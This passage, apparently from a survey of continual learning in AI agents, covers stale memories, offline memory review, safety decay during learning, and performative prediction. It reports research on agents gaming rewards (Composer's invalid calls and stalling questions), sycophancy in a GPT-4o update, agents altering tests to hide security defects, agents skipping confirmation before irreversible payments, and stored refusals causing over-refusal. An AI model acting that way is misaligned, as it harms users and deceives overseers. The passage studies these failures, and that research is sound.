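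A memory that replaced old successes with new ones also reached only 21.0%. It updated an entry only after a new success, but the outdated entry kept steering the agent away from one. The agent in these simulations was a simple program, so the figures show how strong the effect can be but not how often a language model would get stuck. It might notice repeated failures and ignore the entry. Zhou and colleagues did test a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on questions about facts that had changed. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the memory kept every fact and 89.0% when the memory kept only current ones, but they did not test the model without memory.

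In a simulation of changing user preferences, an agent that kept everything in memory succeeded only 13.8% of the time while those preferences were reversed, compared with 83.7% for an agent without memory. The best version of the proposed method for managing memory avoided this harm, reaching 87.2%, but its advantage over having no memory was too small to distinguish from noise over the whole simulation.

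Zhou and colleagues derive that memory does more harm than good when ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that the agent sees an outdated entry, η is the chance that it follows that entry, and b is the benefit from entries that are still correct. A similar calculation works for the payment agent. Suppose it decides 90% of payments correctly without notes and 95% with a correct note. If the note is outdated and points to the wrong decision, the agent finds it 80% of the time and follows it in 75% of those cases, so it makes the wrong decision on 60% of these payments because of the note. It decides the other 40% as well as it would without notes, so it gets 36% of these payments right. The notes then make the agent worse on average once more than about 8.5% of payments involve an outdated note.

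### Retiring old notes without losing good ones

Zhou and colleagues' method files each entry under a key, such as a user's preference for one setting, and counts the outcomes that support it (s) and contradict it (f). It estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

and retires the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. Suppose staff have confirmed 20 times that a customer's payments to one supplier are genuine. On this rule alone, it would take 49 contrary verdicts to retire the note. A second rule therefore retires an entry if fewer than 34% of recent outcomes support it. If "recent" means the last three, two contrary verdicts are enough, but two mistakes by staff would then also remove a correct note. This is the same choice between a short and a long memory that the agent faces in estimating normal payments.

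The method depends on matching entries that concern the same thing. This is easy for a supplier's address but difficult for a lesson such as "be careful with holiday payments". The method also fails when an answer requires combining several facts. In a test with such questions, accuracy was 4%.

Asking a language model to clean up the store can cause new errors. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which, for each new fact, a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five closest stored facts. The model also deleted facts about other people and things, and for 13.3% of facts, the search results no longer contained any version. A mistaken deletion is hard to reverse unless the system keeps an archive, as *MoM* and *TEPA* recommend.

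Even if an agent recognises that a memory is outdated, it may not act on the new information. *STALE* (2026) found this in a test with 400 conflicts between old and new facts. Agents did especially badly when the question itself assumed the old fact, or when one change made several other memories false. In the bank's case, a new employer might change a customer's salary date, usual payees and normal spending, but the agent might update only the employer in its memory.

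### Guesses and lessons that are too general

Some notes are false from the start. An agent that gets an answer wrong may write down its first explanation as a fact. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. If the payment agent sees two frauds on a Tuesday and writes "Tuesday payments are risky", it will hold more payments on Tuesdays. It will then catch a larger share of fraud on Tuesdays than on other days, which may appear to confirm the note. An attacker could also plant a false note.

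Other notes are true, but only for some tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* tested this on code repairs from several recurring families of bugs, over 27 random orderings. An agent that used each lesson only for the family it came from scored 0.063 higher than one that applied every lesson everywhere, and 0.055 higher than one that never learned, so using lessons everywhere was slightly worse than not learning at all. Each lesson had to pass an execution test before the agent could save it, and none of the 63 saved lessons proved harmful in its own family.

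Giving an agent more options can also make it worse at its work. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gave agents more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents in stages, without changing the model's weights or carrying anything over from earlier tasks. The agents then failed some tasks they had done before. In the worst case, scores on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% as the number of helper agents grew.

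### Notes that never reach the agent

A correct note is useless if the agent doesn't see it at the right moment. Lenton and colleagues tested this with 25 kinds of grid puzzle, each with its own hidden rule. Over a series of 200 puzzles, each kind came up eight times, always with a new grid and often after a long gap. The agent could buy up to eight solved examples per puzzle. Each example or wrong answer used one unit of a budget of 16, and an unsolved puzzle used all 16. They also ran every agent with its memory wiped before each puzzle. If U₀ is the share of the budget that the wiped agent uses and U the share that the learning agent uses, then learning saves

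S = (U₀ − U)/U₀

One study ran language models in prime-agent, software that lets a model use tools and write notes. After a series of puzzles, it tested the agents on 100 new puzzles of the same 25 kinds. Notes reduced GLM-5.3 Flash's spending by 25% but saved the smaller Qwen3.5-9B nothing. A simple cache that stored the purchased examples and replayed them for free saved 44% for GLM and 37% for Qwen. GLM had written down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the software showed it only six entries, selected before the next puzzle was known. As a result, GLM saw the relevant rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when an earlier kind of puzzle came back.

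Storage failed in other ways with a different model, GPT-6 Luna. In prime-agent, a note lasted beyond the session only if the agent marked it as global, and the agent never did. In a second system, hermes-agent, the skills loaded every time, but their advice was general and didn't reduce spending.

The agents did much better when explicitly told to write a program for each kind of puzzle, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. GLM then saved 74%, and GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% in three systems. Qwen still saved nothing measurable, except when GLM wrote the notes and both models had the instructions, which let Qwen save 34%. So the larger models could learn from experience, but with the systems' standard instructions they mostly stored the wrong things or failed to retrieve what they had stored.

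Notes gave no measurable benefit on 100 puzzles of kinds that the agents had never seen. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's moves saved 29% on the same puzzles. Part of this came from learning to use the prime-agent software, since untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the puzzles with it, compared with 31 in a plain loop without tools. But the trained model solved between 47 and 52, so it must also have become better at the puzzles. The experiment didn't measure whether the training damaged Qwen's unrelated abilities.

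### Offline review, or "dreaming"

An agent can look later for errors that entered its memory while it was busy. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, finds patterns and reorganises the memory. In November 2026, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* described experiments with dreaming and several kinds of memory.

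In one experiment, Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red, in which a player collects badges by winning major battles. According to InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files totaling roughly 978,000 characters after about 10,000 steps, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had 10 files totaling about 43,000 characters and had won four badges. The older model saved almost everything it came across, while the newer one mainly saved strategies, conclusions and current plans. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference was due to having fewer notes.

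An error from the same game is better evidence for review. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building near a cave, so it misjudged where it was and kept returning to a route it had already covered. A later review checked the note against the original record of the session and corrected it. Claude then got through the cave and reached the next city, while the version with the false note never did. This comparison isolates the effect of the correction, although it is a single case. It also shows why an agent should keep the original records, because without them the review could only have checked the false note against other notes, some of which the agent may have based on it.

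In another experiment, Claude built a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents of a software company. As it improved the wiki over 128 sessions, its accuracy on 25 test questions rose from 13% to 48%. The benefit over ordinary search was smaller. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for developers, Opus 5's answers to 25 questions about company documents met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and search together, and 53% with search alone. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki gave no clear gain, and building and maintaining it took extra computation.

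The wiki was more useful for merger questions that required facts from several documents. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, reports that answers met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. Lorica also reports that when several agents updated a shared table of contract terms at the same time, the table kept only 41 of 57 required facts. Rebuilding the memory with one page per contract preserved all 57.

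What an agent saves depends on the model and its instructions. On database questions from Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 saved only untested guesses, while Opus 5 saved rules it had checked, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026). Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. But a rigid instruction to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory.

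### How to tell whether experience has helped

An agent's score can rise for reasons other than learning. Suppose the payment agent decides 90% of payments correctly in January and 95% in December. The payments may have become easier, or the developer may have installed a better model. To measure the effect of experience, the bank can rerun the December payments through the same agent with its memory wiped. If the wiped agent gets 94% right, experience added only one percentage point. If it gets 96% right, experience made the agent worse, even though its score rose.

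Asawa and colleagues' measure of this benefit is:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In the first case, the gain is (95 − 94)/(100 − 94), or about 17%. All 12 systems tested had a positive average gain, the lowest being 6.2%, but experience made some of them worse at particular tasks.

A large gain can reflect a poor starting point. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a gain of 18.2%, but its score was only 3.5% of the way from GPT-5.4's score without experience to the maximum. With its full history in context, Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 25.4% and got 22.3% of the way. Qwen's weak start in prime-agent similarly left it more room to improve. It therefore makes sense to also compare the agent with the simplest alternative, such as a cache of past examples or a plain record of the conversation.

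Neither comparison shows whether an agent keeps its old abilities, which requires testing it again on earlier tasks. Some benchmarks do this. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, which builds sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test memory and the combination of skills across tasks. AgentCL also repeats a sequence or brings back an earlier task to test what the agent has kept.

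Experience helps most when tasks share a structure that the agent can discover and feedback shows whether the agent has found it. Claude Code achieved 65.1% of the possible improvement in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database questions. Systems hardly improved on medical cohort studies, apparently because coincidental correlations misled them. The payment agent can readily learn what each customer normally spends, because the same customers return and feedback on held payments is quick. Rare kinds of fraud are much harder to learn about, because the agent may have only two or three cases to generalise from.

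## Can learning erode safe behaviour when nobody is attacking?

Yes. In several experiments, agents that learned only from ordinary work became more likely to write malicious code on request, skip safety checks or take irreversible actions without asking. The two main causes are that learning to succeed at tasks can remove safe habits that the agent's new experience doesn't reinforce, and that feedback often measures something slightly different from what people want. The effect varies a lot between models, and some hardly change.

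### Safe habits that new experience doesn't protect

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests and to check before doing something irreversible. An agent whose weights change can forget these habits like any other ability, and an agent with fixed weights can lose them if its notes and procedures push it towards finishing the task. Safe habits are especially vulnerable because they rarely bring a benefit.

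Suppose the payment agent looks up every payee in a fraud register. Each lookup costs €0.10 in delays. One payment in 20,000 goes to a payee on the register, and stopping it saves €10,000. The lookup is worth €0.50 per payment on average, five times its cost. But the chance that no such payee turns up in 5,000 payments is (1 − 1/20,000)^5,000, or about 78%. In that case, the lookups have cost €500 and saved nothing, so if the agent revises its procedures to improve its results, it will drop the lookup.

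### Feedback that only approximates what people want

Suppose instead that customers rate the agent's decisions from one to five stars, and that nine in ten of the payments it holds are genuine and the rest are thefts. Customers give one star when it holds a genuine payment and five when it stops a theft, so holding earns 1.4 stars on average. If approving a genuine payment earned five stars and approving a theft earned one, approving them all would average 4.6. But if a needless hold costs €5 and a theft €800, holding costs an average of €4.50 per payment and approving costs €80. An agent that learned from the ratings would score higher by approving all these payments, including the thefts, which is reward hacking.

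Automatic feedback can be wrong too. *COBALT* (2026) gave coding models incorrect test cases that the models could not edit. Even the latest models often changed their programs to satisfy these tests.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and criticised safe but inconvenient behaviour. By the third round of tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely in 94.0% of cases with this feedback and 84.3% without it. Both figures are high because the researchers had already put misleading entries in the agent's memory, so only the difference reflects the feedback.

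### Experiments on "misevolution"

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines misevolution as learning that changes an agent in unintended and harmful ways. It tests changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

Researchers compared the safety of models before and after self-training, which changes a model's weights. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. All the models that trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A computer-use agent that practised on its own recent failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

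To test memory, the researchers had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned, without changing its weights. They then asked it for malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of requests with notes, it neither refused nor succeeded.

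They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a list of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did what had earned good ratings before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the list of past actions, no model did anything unsafe.

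In the tool tests, the agent wrote a program for a harmless job and then got a similar job with a security risk. For example, it might write a tool for unpacking archives and later get an archive that writes files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of these cases on average. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was unsafe, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

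An automatic search for better workflows tried different sequences of steps and kept those that did best on coding problems. In the winning workflow, the agent made three independent attempts and then chose among them. With this seemingly harmless workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%, and carried out 83.1%, up from 54.4%. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful when the request was for a malicious program.

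### Gradual decay and sudden change

Shao and colleagues measured safety every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training and found that it declined gradually. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that learned through memory, and asked it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

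A bank that tests its agent monthly would probably notice in time if the agent declined gradually, but a sudden change could do weeks of damage between two tests. But memory doesn't always cause sudden changes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that unsafe behaviour rose early as agents built up memory, and then stayed high. None of the seven models recovered its original level of safety.

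### How strong is the evidence?

Shao and colleagues' results have several weaknesses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, the researchers designed the 40 histories so that the wrong action had earned good ratings, and the evidence for the sudden change comes from ten test questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, judged many of the answers, although people also judged the 40 cases.

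*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the same laboratory, repeated the 40 cases with 11 newer models. Ten became less safe with the past cases in memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. In sales, the ten affected models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, so learning does not explain all of their unsafe answers there.

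Zhao and colleagues provide more independent evidence from agents that gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in a simulated household. When the researchers then gave them harmful browser tasks, the share they carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A related test ruled out longer prompts as the cause. GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful tasks with its experience and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced it.

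Part of this increase comes from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in the household tests where experience had made a safe response unsafe. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the experience had mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. These agents had previously been safe only because they couldn't complete the task.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found that giving five fairly small models written skills for harmless tasks raised their success on such tasks by 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which they took an unsafe action by the same amount. In one case, an agent recognised the danger of microwaving a phone but did it anyway. When the researchers revised the skills over 100 steps using feedback from harmless tasks only, success rose by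 another 9.6 points and unsafe behaviour by another 4.9. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to skills that agents write for themselves.

Safe habits can also survive later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four small open models to use tools safely and then trained them to be more helpful. The models kept 84% of the safety gain. But both stages used the same set of tasks, and Plaut suggests that safe and helpful behaviour overlap in this setting. These conditions are more favourable to keeping a safe habit than months of work in which it never matters. The models also had little safety to lose initially, since they typically acted as soon as they could instead of gathering information.

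### Notes that go beyond what the user said

An agent can also turn a harmless request into a dangerous rule. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents during minor coding chores that they didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about this, which the researchers gave to the same models in new sessions with much higher stakes. In one session, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

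Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of cases. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. A language model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader. The rate was usually lower when the agents were given the original conversation instead of notes, ranging from 10% to 60%.

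Suppose staff tell the payment agent that it needn't call a customer about payments to her landlord, and the agent writes the note "don't call this customer". The note is harmless for payments to the landlord, but it leaves out that condition. If 80 of her next 100 suspicious payments go to the landlord, the agent will also approve the other 20 without calling her.

Memory can also make an agent's feedback too strict or too lenient. After conversations with users who complained about lax feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% without memory. After requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models, in short scenarios designed to reveal the problem, so we can't tell from these figures how often it occurs in normal use.

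### What reduces the harm?

Shao and colleagues tried simply reminding agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. They also added a reminder about safety to the workflow's selection step.

| Source of the change | Unsafe behaviour | Before learning | After learning | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from software bugs | Carrying out malicious code requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
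| Hand-written past cases | Acting against the user or company | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| New workflow | Carrying out malicious code requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The reminders helped but did not restore the original behaviour. Extra safety training after self-training helped only a little, raising one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. In the tests on newer models, a reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales from 100% to 0% but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models became less safe in sales with the reminder.

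Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues combined safety instructions with a tool for correcting memories. This lowered Qwen3-235B's unsafe rate in the third round from 76.9% to 16.7% on questions, but only from 83.1% to 70.0% on tasks with tools. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a guard that checks each tool call before it takes effect. The guard reduced unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, and the agents still did better on harmless tasks than they had without skills.

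It is less clear whether repairs last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether correcting a bad note also corrects the notes an agent derived from it, or whether the problem returns once the agent resumes learning.

### Composer and learning from real users

In March 2026, the software company Cursor described how it keeps training its coding model, Composer, on real use. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Repeating this cycle about every five hours keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour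 past the point where it helps.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users doing real work. The new training brought modest gains. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%.

Composer also found two ways to hack the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 point and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success is worth −0.4 points on average, while a discarded example is worth 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

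Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working code and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Cursor did later report unexpected reward hacking by Composer 2.5 on artificial training tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks in it.

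But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want. It didn't in either of Composer's hacks, and Cursor found the problem with the questions through its own monitoring. Users must also notice the harm soon enough. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may stay hidden for months.

### Harm that users cannot see

Liang and colleagues tested a harm that users would easily miss. Their agents first did ten legitimate repairs in which the code was correct but its test was out of date, so the right fix was to update the test. The agents then received cases in which the test was correct and a safeguard in the code was broken. They could not edit the code, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem.

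In 27 of the 50 cases, the defect weakened security. When they had their notes, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 hid these defects in 77% to 80% of runs, compared with at most 15% without memory. In one case, the code gave unknown users an administrator's rights, and most of the altered tests passed only if an unknown user could delete data. The person who asked for the repair would see only that every test passed. If Composer made such an edit, the edit would probably stay in the code and draw no complaint, so Cursor's training would reward it.

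Stronger models are not always safer in this respect. On a benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. But the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%.

### Harm that users like

Users may also reward harmful behaviour because they enjoy it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

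The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. OpenAI's early assessment, quoted in Willison (2025), was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial individually but together weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This was a much slower form of learning from use than Composer's, because OpenAI released the result as a single update.

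The case both supports and undermines Cursor's argument. Users exposed the problem quickly, but through public complaints rather than ratings. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt before the release that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial had rated it well.

Simulations suggest that the risk extends beyond flattery to dishonesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes four open models trained on conversations that simulated users had rated highly. The models became more dishonest when those users were biased than when they were unbiased.

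### Could learning change an agent's goals?

A more speculative concern is that learning could change what an agent is trying to achieve. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen. An agent may pick up unwanted aims from its daily work, because nobody selects that work with safety in mind, as developers can with training tasks. An agent that reflects on its work may start to examine its broader motives and replace several with one simpler principle. If agents share a memory, an aim that leads them to seek influence might spread because the agents that hold it promote it.

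For example, the payment agent may find that preventing theft and avoiding delays conflict every day. On reflection, it might adopt the single aim of minimising complaints, which fits most of its past decisions. But that aim would favour approving thefts that customers are unlikely to notice. If the agent wrote this aim into a shared store, the bank's other agents could adopt it too.

This is an argument, not an experimental finding. The closest evidence concerns its first step. Liang and colleagues studied the notes that agents wrote when users asked for speed in a single chore. Depending on the model, between 77% and 99% of the notes about the request recorded a lasting goal. Only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task. But the notes recorded what the agent thought the user wanted, so they don't show that an agent reconsidered its own motives. People can also read and delete these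 notes.

There are also reasons to expect less trouble. Current agents learn fairly little from experience, written memories give people more to monitor, and continued learning could help developers correct bad behaviour sooner. Reflection might also make good values more consistent. One proposed test is to train models with conflicting goals and observe which goals remain after they reflect. The concern is more serious for agents that learn through their weights, which people can hardly read.

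## What happens when an agent's actions change what it learns from?

An agent's actions affect which outcomes it sees and can also change how people, machines and other learners behave. In both cases, the agent can draw correct conclusions from its data and still get worse at its task, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

### Outcomes the agent never sees

So far, staff have called the customer about every payment that the agent held. If the bank drops the calls to save money and lets the agent refuse payments outright, the agent will still learn whether the payments it approves were genuine, but not the ones it refuses.

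The customer in the earlier example has a normal payment m of €100 and starts paying a supplier €400 at a time. With the calls, two verdicts were enough to raise her limit above €400. Without them, the agent refuses the first payment, gets no verdict and leaves m at €100, so it also refuses every later €400 payment. Its learning rule hasn't changed, but it now treats her exactly as a frozen agent would.

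This is the problem of selective labels. It also occurs in hiring, where an employer learns how well a candidate performs only if it hires them. Ordinary tests miss wrongful refusals because they cover only cases with known outcomes. If the payment agent correctly approves 9,000 genuine payments and wrongly refuses another 1,000, its record on known outcomes is perfect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending models on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

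Retraining can make such a mistake worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are type A and the rest are type B. The model has a single weight θ, which can't be negative. It raises type B's score and lowers type A's by the same amount. If the lender saw every outcome, retraining would set θ to 0 and the lender would accept everyone. But at any θ above 0, the lender accepts only type B, so it sees only their outcomes. They all repay, so retraining moves θ to the highest value allowed, although the applicants haven't changed.

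Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the observed outcomes together with a worst-case loss for the rejected applicants. The lender must supply a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. For a common type of model, the error this method adds to one round of retraining is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected times the average width of the range. If the lender rejects 20% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the range is 0 to 1 and the product is 0.2. If it knows their chance of repaying is between 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.06. In a lending simulation, the method performed nearly as well as a model trained on all the outcomes. But it works only if the range is correct, and a bank that never checks refused payments has little evidence for choosing a range.

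### What exploration costs

Exploration means taking an action that currently looks worse in order to learn what it leads to. Suppose one of the first 20 payments to a new online marketplace was a theft. The agent estimates a theft rate of 5% and refuses all later payments to it. If refusing a legitimate payment costs €5 and approving a theft costs €800, refusing is cheaper whenever the theft rate is above about 0.6%, so it makes sense given the agent's estimate. But if the true rate is 0.1%, refusing costs about €4.20 more per payment than approving, or about €42,000 over 10,000 payments.

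The agent could approve 100 of these payments, chosen at random, as a test. If the theft rate is 5%, the test costs about €3,500 on average, and the chance of seeing no theft is only 0.6%. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no theft is 90%. If the agent then approves all the remaining payments when the test shows no thefts and refuses them otherwise, the test is worthwhile as long as the chance that the true rate is 0.1% is more than about one in eight. This allows for wrong results in both directions. A test of this size couldn't distinguish 0.5% from 0.7%, but the wrong choice would then cost less than €1 per payment.

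Random selection also makes the data easier to correct. If the agent approves each suspicious payment with a probability of 5%, it can count each outcome it sees 20 times to get an unbiased estimate of the theft rate. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) cites the same correction for predictive policing, in which police discover crimes only where they patrol and may then send more patrols there. The correction fails if the agent never approves a certain kind of payment, because there are no outcomes to count.

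The bank's phone calls were a safer form of exploration because staff could get a verdict before any money left the account. Calling about a random tenth of refused payments would restore part of the benefit. The customer with the €400 payments needs two verdicts, so she would have to attempt an average of 20 payments before her limit was high enough.

Agents often explore too little without such a rule. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, for example, outdated memories kept the agent from trying the right tool.

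### When the world responds

The refusals in these examples hid outcomes but didn't change them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults and the bank retrains its model on that result, its prediction appears to have been right.

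Suppose the payment agent estimates the average payment of a group of business customers and sets their limit accordingly. Some customers split large bills to stay under the limit, so a higher estimate leads to larger payments. Let θ be the estimate in units of €100, and suppose next month's average is 1 + εθ, where ε is the strength of the customers' reaction. If the agent always uses the latest average as its new estimate, then

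θ(next) = 1 + εθ

With ε = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, θ goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and settles at 2, where the agent expects payments of €200 and customers pay €200. With ε = 1.2, θ runs 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keeps growing. The agent's learning would not stop this growth, though it would end eventually because real customers would run out of bills to pay.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for an agent that retrains fully in each round on the data its last model produced. It converges to a single stable point if

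ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. This shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ, so each dataset has one clearly best model. It must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

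Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the payment example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

Retraining may never settle if any of these assumptions fails. For example, suppose thieves use a certain trick only when the agent rates its risk below 50%. If the rating is high, they stop, so the next batch of data contains no thefts and the agent lowers the rating to 0%. The thieves then return, every payment of this kind in the next batch is a theft, and the agent raises the rating to 100%. This cycle repeats forever. The theorem also doesn't cover most agents built on language models, since a neural network's loss isn't convex and an agent that rewrites its notes isn't minimising a loss in this sense.

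Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Suppose a higher estimate leads to a lower outcome, with ε = −1.2. Retraining on the latest round gives 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and ever wider swings. Retraining on the average of the last two rounds gives 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66 and settles at about 0.45. Old data hindered the agent when the environment drifted on its own, but here it can stop the agent from overreacting. Averaging doesn't help with ε = 1.2, because a higher estimate then raises the outcome, which raises the next estimate further.

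### Why a stable point may be a bad one

At a stable point, the model fits the data it produces, but another model might have a lower error on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two groups, X = 1 and X = −1. The chance of some outcome is ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

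With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts that 64% of the first group will have the outcome, and 64% do. The model with the lowest error predicts 75%, but only 67.5% do. Its exaggerated prediction makes people's behaviour more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.230 to 0.225.

So neither model is necessarily good for the people it affects. If the payment agent holds so many of a customer's payments that she moves her salary and regular bills to another bank, the few payments left on her account will look irregular. Treating them as suspicious will then fit the data, and retraining won't change that.

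*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers often aim for stability because a stable model is easier to find and verify than the best one. Aiming for stability is reasonable when reactions are weak. If a unit change in the data changes the loss by at most L, the stable and best parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart. Stability is less reassuring when reactions are strong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learners whose average regret falls to zero reach a generalised form of stability no matter how people respond, but it also cites cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss.

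### Controllers that tune themselves

Engineers have dealt with similar feedback loops since the 1950s in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs a machine. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021), an early rule that adjusted settings to reduce the controller's error could make the system unstable. Engineers later found rules they could prove stable, but only by assuming they knew important facts about the machine's structure.

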